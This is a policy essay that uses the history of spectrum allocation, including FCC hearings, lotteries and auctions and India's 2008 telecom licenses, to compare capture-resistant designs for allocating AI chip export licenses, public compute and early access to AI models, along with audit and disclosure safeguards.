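In 1959, while the Miami case was still open, the economist Ronald Coase proposed selling licenses to the highest bidder, as a law student, Leo Herzel, had suggested eight years earlier. Defenders of hearings usually argued that frequencies were scarce and that there would be chaos if the government did not choose who used them. Coase answered that land is scarce too, and that there would also be chaos if anyone could build a house on someone else's crops. The remedy for land, he argued, is to define who owns which plot and let people buy and sell (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Applied Transaction Cost Economics*, 2023). The government could likewise define the right to use a frequency in a given place without deciding who deserved it.

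Broadcasters were already buying and selling stations along with their licenses, so licenses already had a market, and the government was letting the first owner keep the proceeds. Even so, experts mocked the idea of auctioning licenses and the industry opposed it, according to *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase* (Hazlett, Porter and Smith, 2009).

A more serious objection to auctions was that free licenses let the government ask for something in return, such as local news or educational programs. In *Auctioning Spectrum Rights*, an FCC staff paper, Kwerel and Strack (2001) replied that the government can attach the same conditions to a license it sells. Hazlett argues that politicians preferred free licenses because the conditions were vague. The US Constitution stops officials from telling a station what to say, but a station that must renew its free license has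 good reason not to annoy them. When Congress allowed auctions in 1993, it exempted broadcasting, which fits his explanation. Lobbying by broadcasters, who feared that they would have to pay next, could also explain the exemption.

### The lotteries of the 1980s

The FCC had too many cellular licenses to award them all through hearings. There were more than 1,400, two in each of 734 local markets. It held hearings for the 30 largest markets, then used lotteries for the rest from 1984 to 1989. Commissioner James Quello partly dissented, writing in Quello (1984), *Statement of FCC Commissioner James H. Quello Dissenting in Part*, that the FCC was ignoring significant differences between applicants.

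A fair lottery prevents favoritism in choosing the winner, but the license was still free and valuable. Applicants had to show that they could build a phone network, so firms known as application mills sold engineering plans and financial documents to anyone. The FCC received nearly 400,000 applications. Hazlett estimates that applicants wasted between $500 million and $1 billion on them, or roughly $1,250 to $2,500 per application.

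Entering made sense for each applicant. In 1989 a group of dentists won the license for Cape Cod, Massachusetts, and soon sold it to the phone company Southwestern Bell for $41 million. The lotteries drew an average of about 284 applications per license. At that average, a chance at Cape Cod would have been worth

$41 million ÷ 284 ≈ $144,000.

Resale usually moved licenses to companies that could run a network, but the deals took time, and a company that wanted to combine neighboring areas had to bargain with many separate winners. More than a decade after the lotteries ended, the FCC noted that four rural markets still had no licensee because it had disqualified the original winners.

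### How the auctions work

Congress allowed spectrum auctions in August 1993. Evan Kwerel, the FCC economist who led their design, said in the Technology Policy Institute's *Beauty Contests to Auctions* (2024) that the government needed revenue and the existing system had stopped working. Phone companies had less reason to object than broadcasters because they were already paying lottery winners for spectrum.

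The FCC had no auction experts, so it asked for comments, and companies hired economists to respond. Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson of Stanford, advising a phone company, proposed the simultaneous multiple-round auction. Critics called it too complicated. Milgrom's client refused to pay for a demonstration, so Milgrom himself paid an assistant to program one in Excel and gave the disk to Evan Kwerel, an FCC economist. A likely bidder had helped pay for the auction's design, but the FCC could test the proposal and other companies could challenge it.

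In this type of auction, bidding on all the licenses opens at once:

1. In each round, companies bid on any licenses they want.
2. The FCC publishes the highest bid on each license and sets a higher minimum for the next round.
3. A company must keep bidding or hold a leading bid, or it loses the right to continue. This stops companies from waiting to see what others do.
4. Bidding on every license closes together, after a round with no new bids.

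Suppose there are two licenses, East and West. Alpha wants one of them and values East at $60 million and West at $50 million. Beta wants only East, which it values at $56 million, and Gamma wants only West, which it values at $35 million. Bids start at $20 million and rise in steps of $10 million.

| Round | New bids | Leader on East | Leader on West |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alpha and Beta on East, Gamma on West | Beta, $20m (tie broken by lot) | Gamma, $20m |
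| 2 | Alpha on East | Alpha, $30m | Gamma, $20m |
| 3 | Beta on East | Beta, $40m | Gamma, $20m |
| 4 | Alpha on West | Beta, $40m | Alpha, $30m |
| 5 | None | Beta wins | Alpha wins |

Alpha switches to West in round 4 because it would gain $20 million by buying West at $30 million, but only $10 million by buying East at $50 million. The winners value their licenses at $106 million in total. If the FCC had sold East first, Alpha might have outbid Beta and left West to Gamma, for a total value of only $95 million.

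The design works less well when licenses are worth more together than separately. A company that needs both East and West to run a network may pay a high price for East and then lose West. Economists call this the exposure problem, and some later auctions avoid it by letting companies bid on packages of licenses.

### Revenue, delay and efficiency

The first auction, in July 1994, sold ten paging licenses for $617 million in five days. By the end of 2008 the FCC had held 73 auctions and collected $52.6 billion, according to Hazlett and colleagues. A single auction that ended in 2021 raised about $81 billion.

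Auctions were also quicker. The table shows the FCC's own average times from application to award, as reported in RCR Wireless' *Spectrum Auctions Work, FCC Tells Congress in 42-Page Report*. The averages cover different kinds of license, so the allocation method may not explain the whole difference.

| Method | Average time | How applicants competed | Who got the rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearings | 720 days | Lawyers, promises and influence | The winner |
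| Lotteries | 412 days | Number of applications | The winner, often through resale |
| Auctions | 233 days | Money | Mostly the government |

The Congressional Budget Office also concluded that auctions had distributed licenses quickly, efficiently and cheaply compared with the older methods. Hazlett and colleagues used a rule of thumb to estimate that auctions avoided about $17 billion in economic losses. That is about a third of the revenue and seems to reflect the harm that raising the same money through taxes would have done. If so, it is weak evidence about whether the right companies got the licenses.

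Auction prices can also be far from efficient. Bulow, Levin and Milgrom describe an auction in which a new entrant paid much less for nearly nationwide coverage than its rivals paid for comparable licenses.

Kwerel and Strack disputed the common fear that companies would pass the cost of their bids on to customers. They argued that competition sets the price of a phone call, just as a landlord who overpaid for a house can't charge more rent than the neighbors. They also argued that a small company with a good plan could borrow the money to bid. This second argument is less convincing, since lenders often misjudge new companies, and Congress had told the FCC to help small bidders.

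### Politics moves into the rules

An official running an auction can't give a license to a friend who bids too little, but politics can affect what is for sale, who may bid and who gets a discount. Scott Wallsten of the Technology Policy Institute pointed out that companies still lobby over whether a frequency band should be licensed, shared or open to anyone. Milgrom described a trick from other countries, where a government with four established companies would cap each at a quarter of the spectrum, so all four could get their share without outbidding each other.

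The FCC's pioneer preferences promised licenses to companies that had developed new technology, which made sense when every license was free. After Congress approved auctions, the FCC still planned to give four companies free licenses, some covering very large cities, according to the record of a House hearing, *FCC Implementation of Spectrum Auctions* (1994). Congress later made the three mobile phone pioneers pay, but at a discount of about 15%. The Washington Post's parent company owned most of one of them, and competitors attacked the terms as a giveaway. The FCC had chosen the three for their technology, so their connections don't prove favoritism, but officials had again had to judge merit to choose them.

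Bidding credits give discounts to small companies. FCC records show that in one auction, a 35% credit cut the price of a Wisconsin license from $179,000 to $116,350. Credits can bring in new competitors, but they can also change who wins. With a 25% credit, a company willing to pay $90 million can bid $120 million and beat a rival that values the license at $110 million.

The FCC went further in 1995 and 1996, when it reserved a set of mobile phone licenses for smaller companies and let them pay over ten years. NextWave bid about $4.7 billion, roughly half the total, but could not pay and filed for bankruptcy in 1998. The FCC canceled the licenses and resold them in 2001 for about $16 billion, but in 2003 the Supreme Court ruled that the cancellation had violated bankruptcy law. Much of the spectrum lay unused during the dispute. Reed Hundt, the FCC chairman at the time of the auction, later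 conceded mistakes. Critics quoted in the Benton Institute's *Spectrum Auctions and Lessons Learned* blamed the decision to exclude larger companies as well as the payment plan.

Large companies also learned to use the credits. In an auction that ended in January 2015, two little-known bidders, Northstar and SNR, claimed $3.3 billion in small-business discounts on winning bids of $13.3 billion. The satellite television company Dish owned 85% of each. Dish said it had disclosed the arrangements and followed earlier FCC decisions. The FCC refused the discounts because it found that Dish controlled both companies, and the courts eventually upheld its decision.

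Publishing every bid made favoritism by officials easier to spot, but it also helped bidders coordinate. In a 1996–97 auction, US West was competing with a smaller company, McLeod, for Rochester, Minnesota, which was market number 378. US West then bid $313,378 and $62,378 for two Iowa licenses that McLeod was winning. The last three digits pointed to Rochester, and McLeod stopped bidding there. The FCC later made companies choose from preset amounts, so they could no longer put market numbers in their bids.

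### India's 2008 telecom licenses

India used first come, first served, a rule that sounds even simpler than an auction. In 2007 the telecommunications minister, A. Raja, was preparing to issue new mobile phone licenses, which came with spectrum. He belonged to a regional party in Prime Minister Manmohan Singh's coalition. A national license would cost ₹16.58 billion (about $420 million). An auction had set that price in 2001, when India had about 4 million mobile subscribers, compared with more than 200 million in 2007.

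A license at the old price was a bargain, so companies rushed to apply. On September 24, 2007, the ministry announced that it would take applications until October 1, and it received 575. In November Singh wrote to Raja suggesting an auction, where legally and technically feasible, and the finance ministry questioned the price, but Raja went ahead.

On January 10, 2008, the ministry announced that it would consider only applications that had arrived by September 25, which left 232. It also gave priority to the companies that first met the conditions for a license, including payment, rather than to those that had applied first. That afternoon it gave applicants less than an hour to collect their letters. Some had bank drafts ready that were dated before the announcement, which suggests that they knew what was coming.

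The ministry issued 122 licenses. Within months, foreign companies were buying shares in some of the winners for far more than the licenses had cost. Swan Telecom, which had paid ₹15.4 billion for its licenses, sold about 45% of itself to Etisalat of the United Arab Emirates for $900 million. Defenders noted that the money went into the company to build a network, not to its original owners. But the sale valued a company with almost no customers at about $2 billion, mainly because of its licenses.

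In 2010 India's national auditor estimated that the government had lost up to ₹1.76 trillion, or about $39 billion. The figure was contested from the start. It was the highest of several estimates, which started at about ₹580 billion, and was based on prices from a 2010 auction of spectrum for faster 3G services. Raja's successor, Kapil Sibal, claimed that there had been no loss because cheap licenses had kept call prices low. When the government auctioned some of the spectrum in November 2012, it raised only ₹94 billion. That result doesn't settle the dispute either, because the minimum prices were high and investors had become wary of India's telecom market.

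India's Supreme Court canceled all 122 licenses in February 2012, calling the process arbitrary and unconstitutional. It held that first come, first served favors people with access to officials, because they can learn early when to apply. Foreign investors who had bought into the winning companies lost heavily, whether or not they had known of any irregularity. Later that year the court clarified that the constitution doesn't require auctions for every natural resource.

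Prosecutors had charged Raja and others with taking bribes, including ₹2 billion that reached a television channel linked to his party. The defendants said the money was a loan. In December 2017 a trial judge acquitted everyone, ruling that the prosecution had failed to prove its case and that unclear policies had made the events look more suspicious. In 2024 the Delhi High Court agreed to hear the investigators' appeal.

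The cancellation and the acquittals are compatible because a court can strike down an arbitrary procedure without knowing why an official adopted it, while a bribery conviction requires proof of an exchange. The moved cutoff date and the early bank drafts are good evidence that some companies had inside access, but they do not prove patronage.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Spectrum regulators can tolerate some mistakes because license holders can resell their licenses. The dentists who won the Cape Cod cellular license in a lottery, for example, didn't have to run a phone network because they could sell the license. With chips, resale can be the diversion that export controls are meant to prevent, so an official who approves the wrong buyer can't rely on the market to correct the error.

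An auction also works only if the highest bidder is an acceptable winner, and the highest bidder for AI chips might be a front for a foreign military. A government could screen bidders first, but that would bring back much of the discretion the auction was supposed to remove. The FCC also screens bidders and limits foreign ownership, but a phone network stays in the country, where the FCC can inspect it far more easily than BIS can check on chips in China.

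Foreign sales also change who benefits. American customers gain when a better phone company wins an American spectrum license, but selling chips to a better Chinese developer may strengthen a rival, even though it brings the United States revenue and perhaps influence. The price the developer offers doesn't reflect that risk.

Chips and models lose their value faster than spectrum does. After years of litigation, NextWave's licenses were worth more than it had bid for them, but chips stored that long would be nearly worthless. Early access to a model loses its value even sooner. The customers chosen to try GPT-5.6 Sol had it for only 13 days before everyone else, while the FCC's auctions took an average of 233 days from application to award.

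Price is also a poor way to choose who gets a model first when early access is meant to improve security. A bank could easily outbid a small hospital or the volunteers who maintain a widely used piece of free software, even if a flaw in the hospital's systems or the volunteers' software would harm more people.

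## Which allocation designs resist capture, and what do they cost?

An auction would be a poor way to choose who gets an AI model first, but it would leave officials few valuable favors to grant. Allocating chip licenses and public compute involves similar trade-offs. Estimating how much a company could gain by influencing each kind of decision helps in comparing the alternatives.

### What influence is worth

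A simple estimate is

value of influence = change in the chance of winning × (value of the license − its price).

Suppose a license is worth $100 million to a company. The other numbers here are also invented, and only illustrate how the formula works.

- If an official gives the license away and influence raises the company's chance by 50 percentage points, influence is worth 0.5 × $100 million = $50 million.
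- If the license sells for $90 million at auction and influence raises the chance by the same amount, it is worth 0.5 × ($100 million − $90 million) = $5 million.
- If a company uses influence to enter a free lottery in which each entrant has a 1-in-10 chance, it is worth 0.1 × $100 million = $10 million.

The auction figure depends on competition. If only a few weak bidders took part, the price might be $40 million, and the same influence would then be worth $30 million.

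The formula also shows how much a government can hurt a critic. Refusing a free license to a company that would otherwise have got it costs the company $100 million, while shutting the same company out of an auction it would have won for $90 million costs it $10 million.

Auctions and lotteries shift lobbying toward the rules on who may take part. If the company that would have won at $90 million gets its strongest rival excluded, the price might fall to $40 million. The winner's profit would then rise from $10 million to $60 million, and that $50 million gain is as large as the favor in the free award. In the lottery, disqualifying eight of ten entrants would raise each survivor's chance from 10% to 50%, which is worth $40 million. Lobbying over eligibility is easier to see, because the rules usually affect several companies and the losers can object, but it was still common in spectrum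 auctions.

A company that accepts a favor also risks exposure. If exposure would cost it $200 million, a 5% risk reduces the favor's value by $10 million, and a 25% risk reduces it by $50 million, which is the whole gain from the free award. A government that can't charge for a license can therefore still make favors unprofitable by checking its decisions more often.

### Five designs compared

| Design | Resists favors | Security screening | Access for poorer users | Speed | Resists gaming |
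|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | Well, once the rule exists | Only for risks its drafters foresaw | Good if small orders are exempt | Fast | Poorly |
| Auction | Well, with enough bidders | Needs a separate check | Poor without discounts | Fairly fast | Fairly well |
| Lottery among qualified applicants | Well in the draw, less well at entry | Depends on the entry check | Good | Fast | Poorly, unless entries are limited |
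| Independent or blind scoring | Fairly well | Weak if reviewers can't see names | Mixed; practiced applicants do better | Slow | Fairly well |
| Case-by-case discretion | Poorly | Best | Depends on the official | Often slow | Well, if officials are alert |

General rules can protect small buyers. The Biden administration's Diffusion Rule let a company in a capped country import up to 1,700 chips a year without a license, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia asks US government to ease AI GPU export rules*. The draft that BIS withdrew in March 2026 would apparently have treated orders of fewer than 1,000 GB300s more lightly than large ones, according to an analysis from Shanghai's Fudan University. A startup could use such an exemption without hiring a lobbyist. But a smuggler who wanted 50,000 chips could set up 30 companies and have each order slightly fewer than 1,700.

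A published rule also makes exceptions easier to notice. In March 2026, US officials discussed limiting each Chinese company to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200s, with comparable AMD chips counting toward the limit, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026). License records that came out in November show exactly 75,000 chips for Alibaba but 150,000 for Tencent and its subsidiaries. Officials may have dropped the cap, made an exception for Tencent, or counted its subsidiaries separately, and BIS would have had to say which if it had published a cap.

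Several proposals would base export rules on security criteria. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* suggests matching the performance of chips sold to China to that of China's own chips, and capping the quantity. Rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* would set tighter limits on chips that are easy to smuggle or misuse than on chips with built-in security features. Both rules would apply to every chipmaker, which limits personal favors. But companies would lobby over how to measure Chinese performance or which security features count, and Nvidia has more engineers available to advise regulators than its smaller rivals do.

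Rules for whole countries raise the same issue. Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, considered whether the United States should replace the Diffusion Rule with individually negotiated deals. It recommended keeping some form of country tiers, with better treatment for partners such as India, Israel and Poland. Tiers are clumsy, but a Gulf investor would find it harder to influence a tier than a bilateral deal.

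### Should the government charge?

Charging more for chips would reduce the profit from both favors and smuggling. Tom Hwang, an economist in the Canadian government, notes that economists generally prefer prices to quantity limits for this reason. But he argues in *The Economics of Compute Export Controls* (2026) that the 25% charge on H200 sales is far too small, because buyers in restricted markets will pay several times the normal price. An auction would set a price closer to what they are willing to pay.

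The main objection is that earning money from exports gives a government a reason to approve dangerous ones. The Progressive Policy Institute, a center-left think tank, warned that officials might also start asking other companies for similar fees and deny those that refuse licenses for harmless exports. ITIF's *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* (2025) recommends that the government stop asking chipmakers for a share of revenue and raise money through ordinary taxes instead.

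These objections are strongest against a negotiated percentage, because the officials who assess the risk can also bargain over the fee. In an auction of a fixed quantity, no company could bargain over its own price, but the government could still earn more by setting a higher quantity. Congress would have to repeal the ban on license fees before BIS could hold an auction, and the Constitution's ban on export taxes might still prevent it.

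Giving out a scarce good by lottery instead of selling it can waste value, as car licenses show. Beijing has rationed the right to register a car by lottery, while Shanghai has auctioned it. *The Welfare Cost of Beijing's Lottery Policy* estimates that an auction in Beijing would have produced a net gain of about 20 billion yuan (roughly $3 billion), because some lottery winners cared little about having a car, while some losers would have paid a lot for one. But *Better Lucky Than Rich?* (Li 2018) points out that the comparison is less clear when some users do more harm than others. If the people who bid most for a car also drive most, an auction puts more traffic on the road. An auction of AI chips could likewise do more harm than a lottery if the highest bidder is a military supplier.

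A government could also combine auctions and lotteries. *A New Evaluation Criterion for Allocation Mechanisms* (Rong, Sun and Wang, 2019) analyzes such hybrids and measures how much a buyer's chance depends on its budget. For chips, a government might auction 80% of a quota and draw lots for the rest among small, screened buyers. It would give up some revenue, and it would have to stop large companies from entering the draw through subsidiaries.

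### What lotteries need to work

Since 2022, the British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences, has used a two-stage lottery to award grants of about £10,000. Academic reviewers decide which proposals are good enough, and a random draw decides which of those get money. The Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended* cites a lighter workload for reviewers and less room for unconscious bias as reasons for the change.

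After four rounds of a grant lottery, more scholars from ethnic minorities were applying and winning, and rejected applicants accepted the outcome more readily, according to Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025). More minority scholars may have won largely because more applied. The figures also don't measure the quality of the research, which matters more when the prize is a million GPU hours.

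The US lottery for H-1B visas, which let companies hire skilled foreign workers, shows how people game a draw. Several employers could register the same worker, and each registration gave that worker another chance. For fiscal 2024, more than half of the 758,994 eligible registrations were for workers registered more than once. DHS's *Improving the H-1B Registration Selection Process and Program Integrity* (2024) then gave each worker a single entry, however many employers had registered them. Multiple registrations fell from 408,891 to 47,314 in a year, according to Constangy's *USCIS overhaul of H-1B process results in far fewer multiple registrations*.

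That fix worked because officials can tell people apart, but one owner can easily set up many companies. A chip lottery would therefore have to treat all companies with the same ultimate owner as one entrant, and investigators often struggle to establish who that owner is.

### Safeguards for the decisions that remain

No design removes every judgment, so governments also need ways to notice bad ones.

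| Safeguard | What it can catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | Different treatment of the same objection | Officials can invent reasons afterward |
| Published winners | Unusual numbers of donors or partners | Says nothing about who lost |
| Recusal | Known financial and family ties | Depends on officials to declare them |
| Appeal | Mistakes and unequal treatment | A company may fear offending the agency |
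| Inspector general | Pressure visible in emails and files | The president can remove one |
| Random audit | Favors that nobody reported | Uses staff time and can distort decisions |
| Delayed disclosure | Favors in secret programs | Comes too late for a refused applicant |

Written reasons are most useful if officials must record them before they know which result their superiors want. Publishing the winners helps more if the agency also publishes the number of refusals and typical waiting times. Neither measure costs much.

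Appeals are a weaker safeguard in AI allocation than in ordinary procurement, where a losing bidder can protest, because a chipmaker will soon need another license from the agency it would be accusing. Random audits don't depend on anyone complaining. The Government Accountability Office would be better placed to run them than the Commerce Department's own inspector general, because it works for Congress, while the president can remove inspectors general. President Trump removed more than a dozen in January 2025.

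### What random audits did in Brazil

Brazil has some of the best evidence on random audits. In 2003 its federal audit office, the CGU, began choosing municipalities by public lottery and checking how they had spent federal money. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, explain that the office sent 10 to 15 well-paid auditors for one or two weeks to inspect randomly chosen projects. The auditors could not choose other projects to investigate, which made it harder to use an audit against a political enemy. The CGU then published its findings online.

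Municipalities were audited at random, so Avis and colleagues could compare those that had been audited before with those being audited for the first time. Corruption was about 8% lower in the previously audited municipalities. An audit also increased the likelihood of later legal action by 20%. They estimate that fear of legal consequences explains 72% of the fall in corruption, and that voters' reactions mattered much less.

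A separate experiment tested the threat of an audit. In May 2009 the CGU told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later, which raised their annual audit risk from about 5% to 25%. *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction* (Zamboni and Litschig, 2011) found that the share of purchases with evidence of corruption fell by about 15 percentage points. Most of the drop came from purchases where officials could restrict competition and choose the supplier. Open auctions had less corruption to begin with, and the added audit risk made no difference to them. This suggests that audits are most useful where a government has kept discretion. But officials may have moved the corruption to money the CGU didn't audit, or postponed it for a year.

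Other findings give less reason for optimism:

- The same increase in audit risk did not improve local health services. Auditors could not easily prove that a clinic had closed early, and the penalties were mild.
- Ferrali and Kim, in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, found that the Brazilian audits helped remove corrupt politicians but did little about corrupt bureaucrats.
- In Chile, audits made officials less likely to use auctions at all. Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2024), in *Distortion by Audit*, explain that an auction has more steps, so auditors ran more than twice as many checks on it as on a comparable direct contract and found twice as many infractions.

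Favoritism in chip licensing may resemble the health clinic cases more than the rigged purchases, because an official who hurries a friend's application may break no rule and leave no false receipt. Auditors would have more evidence if BIS had to process applications in order, record each exception, and note every objection that a superior overruled. To avoid the Chilean mistake, they would also have to check discretionary approvals at least as thoroughly as those made under a rule.

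How auditors select cases should depend on how many there are. BIS handled nearly 38,000 applications of all kinds in fiscal 2023, so a 5% sample would have been about 1,900 files. There were only 21 approvals for the H200 and its AMD rival in six months, so auditors could examine all of them and the refusals.

### Secrecy, and favors sold in the open

Officials often object that openness helps adversaries. Thieves can use a list of companies with early access to a hacking model to choose whose passwords to steal, and details of a license application could reveal how the government identified a front company.

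Delayed disclosure answers much of this objection. Once a model is on general release, a stolen password no longer gives a thief special access to it, so OpenAI could have named the first customers for GPT-5.6 Sol after 13 days. Chip licenses need a longer delay because they contain prices and supply plans. A House committee published buyers' names and quantities from a set of H200 decisions about six months after the last one, and BIS could release the same information on a fixed schedule. Some intelligence would have to stay secret for much longer, but auditors with security clearance could see it immediately.

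Publicity does not always stop a favor. The 15% deal with Nvidia and AMD was public. CEPA's *Chip Challenge* compared this "15% cut for a license" to colonial oil concessions, and warned that Europeans would ask why they should give up sales of chipmaking machines to China. Despite criticism from both parties, the administration asked for a larger share of H200 sales four months later.

Disclosure works better when someone can act on it, which fits the Brazilian finding about legal costs. US courts cannot review a chip license simply for being arbitrary. Congress could change that and let judges examine secret evidence in private. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) proposes that any government restriction on frontier models come with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. The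 center is a progressive group and a strong critic of the Trump administration, but these checks would also bind a Democratic president.

### Testing a two-stage design

One way to combine these ideas is to have career staff screen applicants for security, then use a rule, an auction or a lottery to choose among those who pass. Staff would judge whether an applicant was a security risk, but not which of the safe applicants should receive an allocation.

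Companies would still have a reason to influence the screen. Suppose six companies pass and draw lots for two licenses worth $100 million each. Getting a seventh company through would give it a 2-in-7 chance, worth about $29 million. Blocking one of the original six would cost that company about $33 million. Those sums are smaller than the $50 million in the free award, but large enough that the screen needs the strongest safeguards. Political appointees who overrule staff should have to do so in writing, with a copy to an outside auditor. The administration reportedly ignored career staff who warned against upgrading the United Arab Emirates, and a written record would at least let Congress see why.

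The choice of second stage also affects security, because no screen catches everyone. Suppose 100 buyers apply for 20 licenses and 10 of them are fronts for smugglers. The screen stops eight fronts and passes everyone else, which leaves 90 honest buyers and two fronts. In a lottery, the fronts would win on average

20 × 2 ÷ 92 ≈ 0.4 licenses.

Smugglers who get past screening might well win an auction, since they can resell at enormous markups and so outbid honest buyers. An auction therefore makes screening mistakes more harmful.

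#### Chip licenses

For sales to China, a rule is the best second stage. A lottery among a few huge companies would make little sense, and an auction has the legal and security problems already described. BIS could publish a cap per buyer, treat companies under common ownership as one buyer, and let any buyer that passes the screen purchase up to the cap. The drawback is that a buyer with a better use for the chips would get no more than anyone else. The president could also change the cap, but he would have to change it for everyone.

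Some checks have to come after the sale. ITIF would make Chinese buyers agree to activate location verification on their chips as a condition of the license. IAPS's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* proposes outside inspectors. It estimates that about 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a random chip within six months, for about $2.5 million a year. At that rate, the 879,868 chips approved for China would require about 62 inspections a month, costing about $2.2 million a year, if all were delivered.

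That is very cheap for chips worth tens of billions of dollars, though Beijing would have to let the inspectors in. Exporters should not choose their own inspectors, because they would have a reason to pick lenient ones. BIS could assign inspectors at random.

Congress has considered reviewing chip exports itself. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) describes Brian Mast's AI Overwatch Act, which is modeled on the rules for arms sales. It would give lawmakers 30 days to review sales of chips at least as capable as the H20 to adversaries. Such a review may not stop a sale. In 2019 Congress voted to block arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the UAE, but President Trump vetoed the resolutions. People outside the administration would still learn who the buyers were before the chips shipped.

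#### Public compute

A two-stage lottery suits public compute best, because most applicants pose little security risk and reviewers often can't tell which of several good proposals is better. Britain's open call is already close to this design. It uses chance only for middling proposals, so an outstanding project can't lose by bad luck.

Canada could use a similar system for its company fund. The minister would set the budget and eligibility rules before applications opened, and officials would then fund the top group of applicants and draw lots among the next group. Limiting each company to one entry would prevent the simplest kind of gaming. For universities, the limit would have to apply to each research group, or a large university would get no more chances than a small college. Ministers could no longer correct a strange result, so the rules might include an exception that let them do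 so if they published their reasons.

A lottery would suit Britain's Sovereign AI Unit less well, because the unit invests in companies and has to judge which will grow. Published recusals and an outside audit of its refusals would be more useful.

#### Early access to models

Early model access needs clear entry criteria more than a clever second stage. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (June 2026) argued that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get a model cleared.

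The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that writes technical standards, publish criteria that define trusted partners by what they do. The criteria might cover companies that run power grids and volunteers who maintain widely used free software. Officials could then check each applicant's security and admit everyone who passed. If too many passed, officials could start with those whose failure would harm the most people. They could also reserve some places for a draw among smaller organizations, since ranking only by the number of people at risk would leave most small hospitals until last.

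Function-based criteria would also make some abuses harder. The Center for American Progress imagines the government secretly giving the Republican National Committee a new model before an election while refusing it to the Democratic National Committee. Under function-based criteria, both committees would qualify or neither would, depending on whether the criteria covered political parties. Officials could still reject one on security grounds, so refused applicants would need written reasons and an independent appeal.

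The Federation also wants federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to help assess which models are powerful enough to need restricted release. These centers don't rely on AI developers for money, and cleared agencies would still make the final decision. But several rely on another interested party, the Defense Department, which has spent much of 2026 fighting Anthropic in court. The Federation acknowledges that adding another assessor would take time and money. A two-week assessment would use almost half of the 30 days that the June order allows the government before trusted partners get a model.
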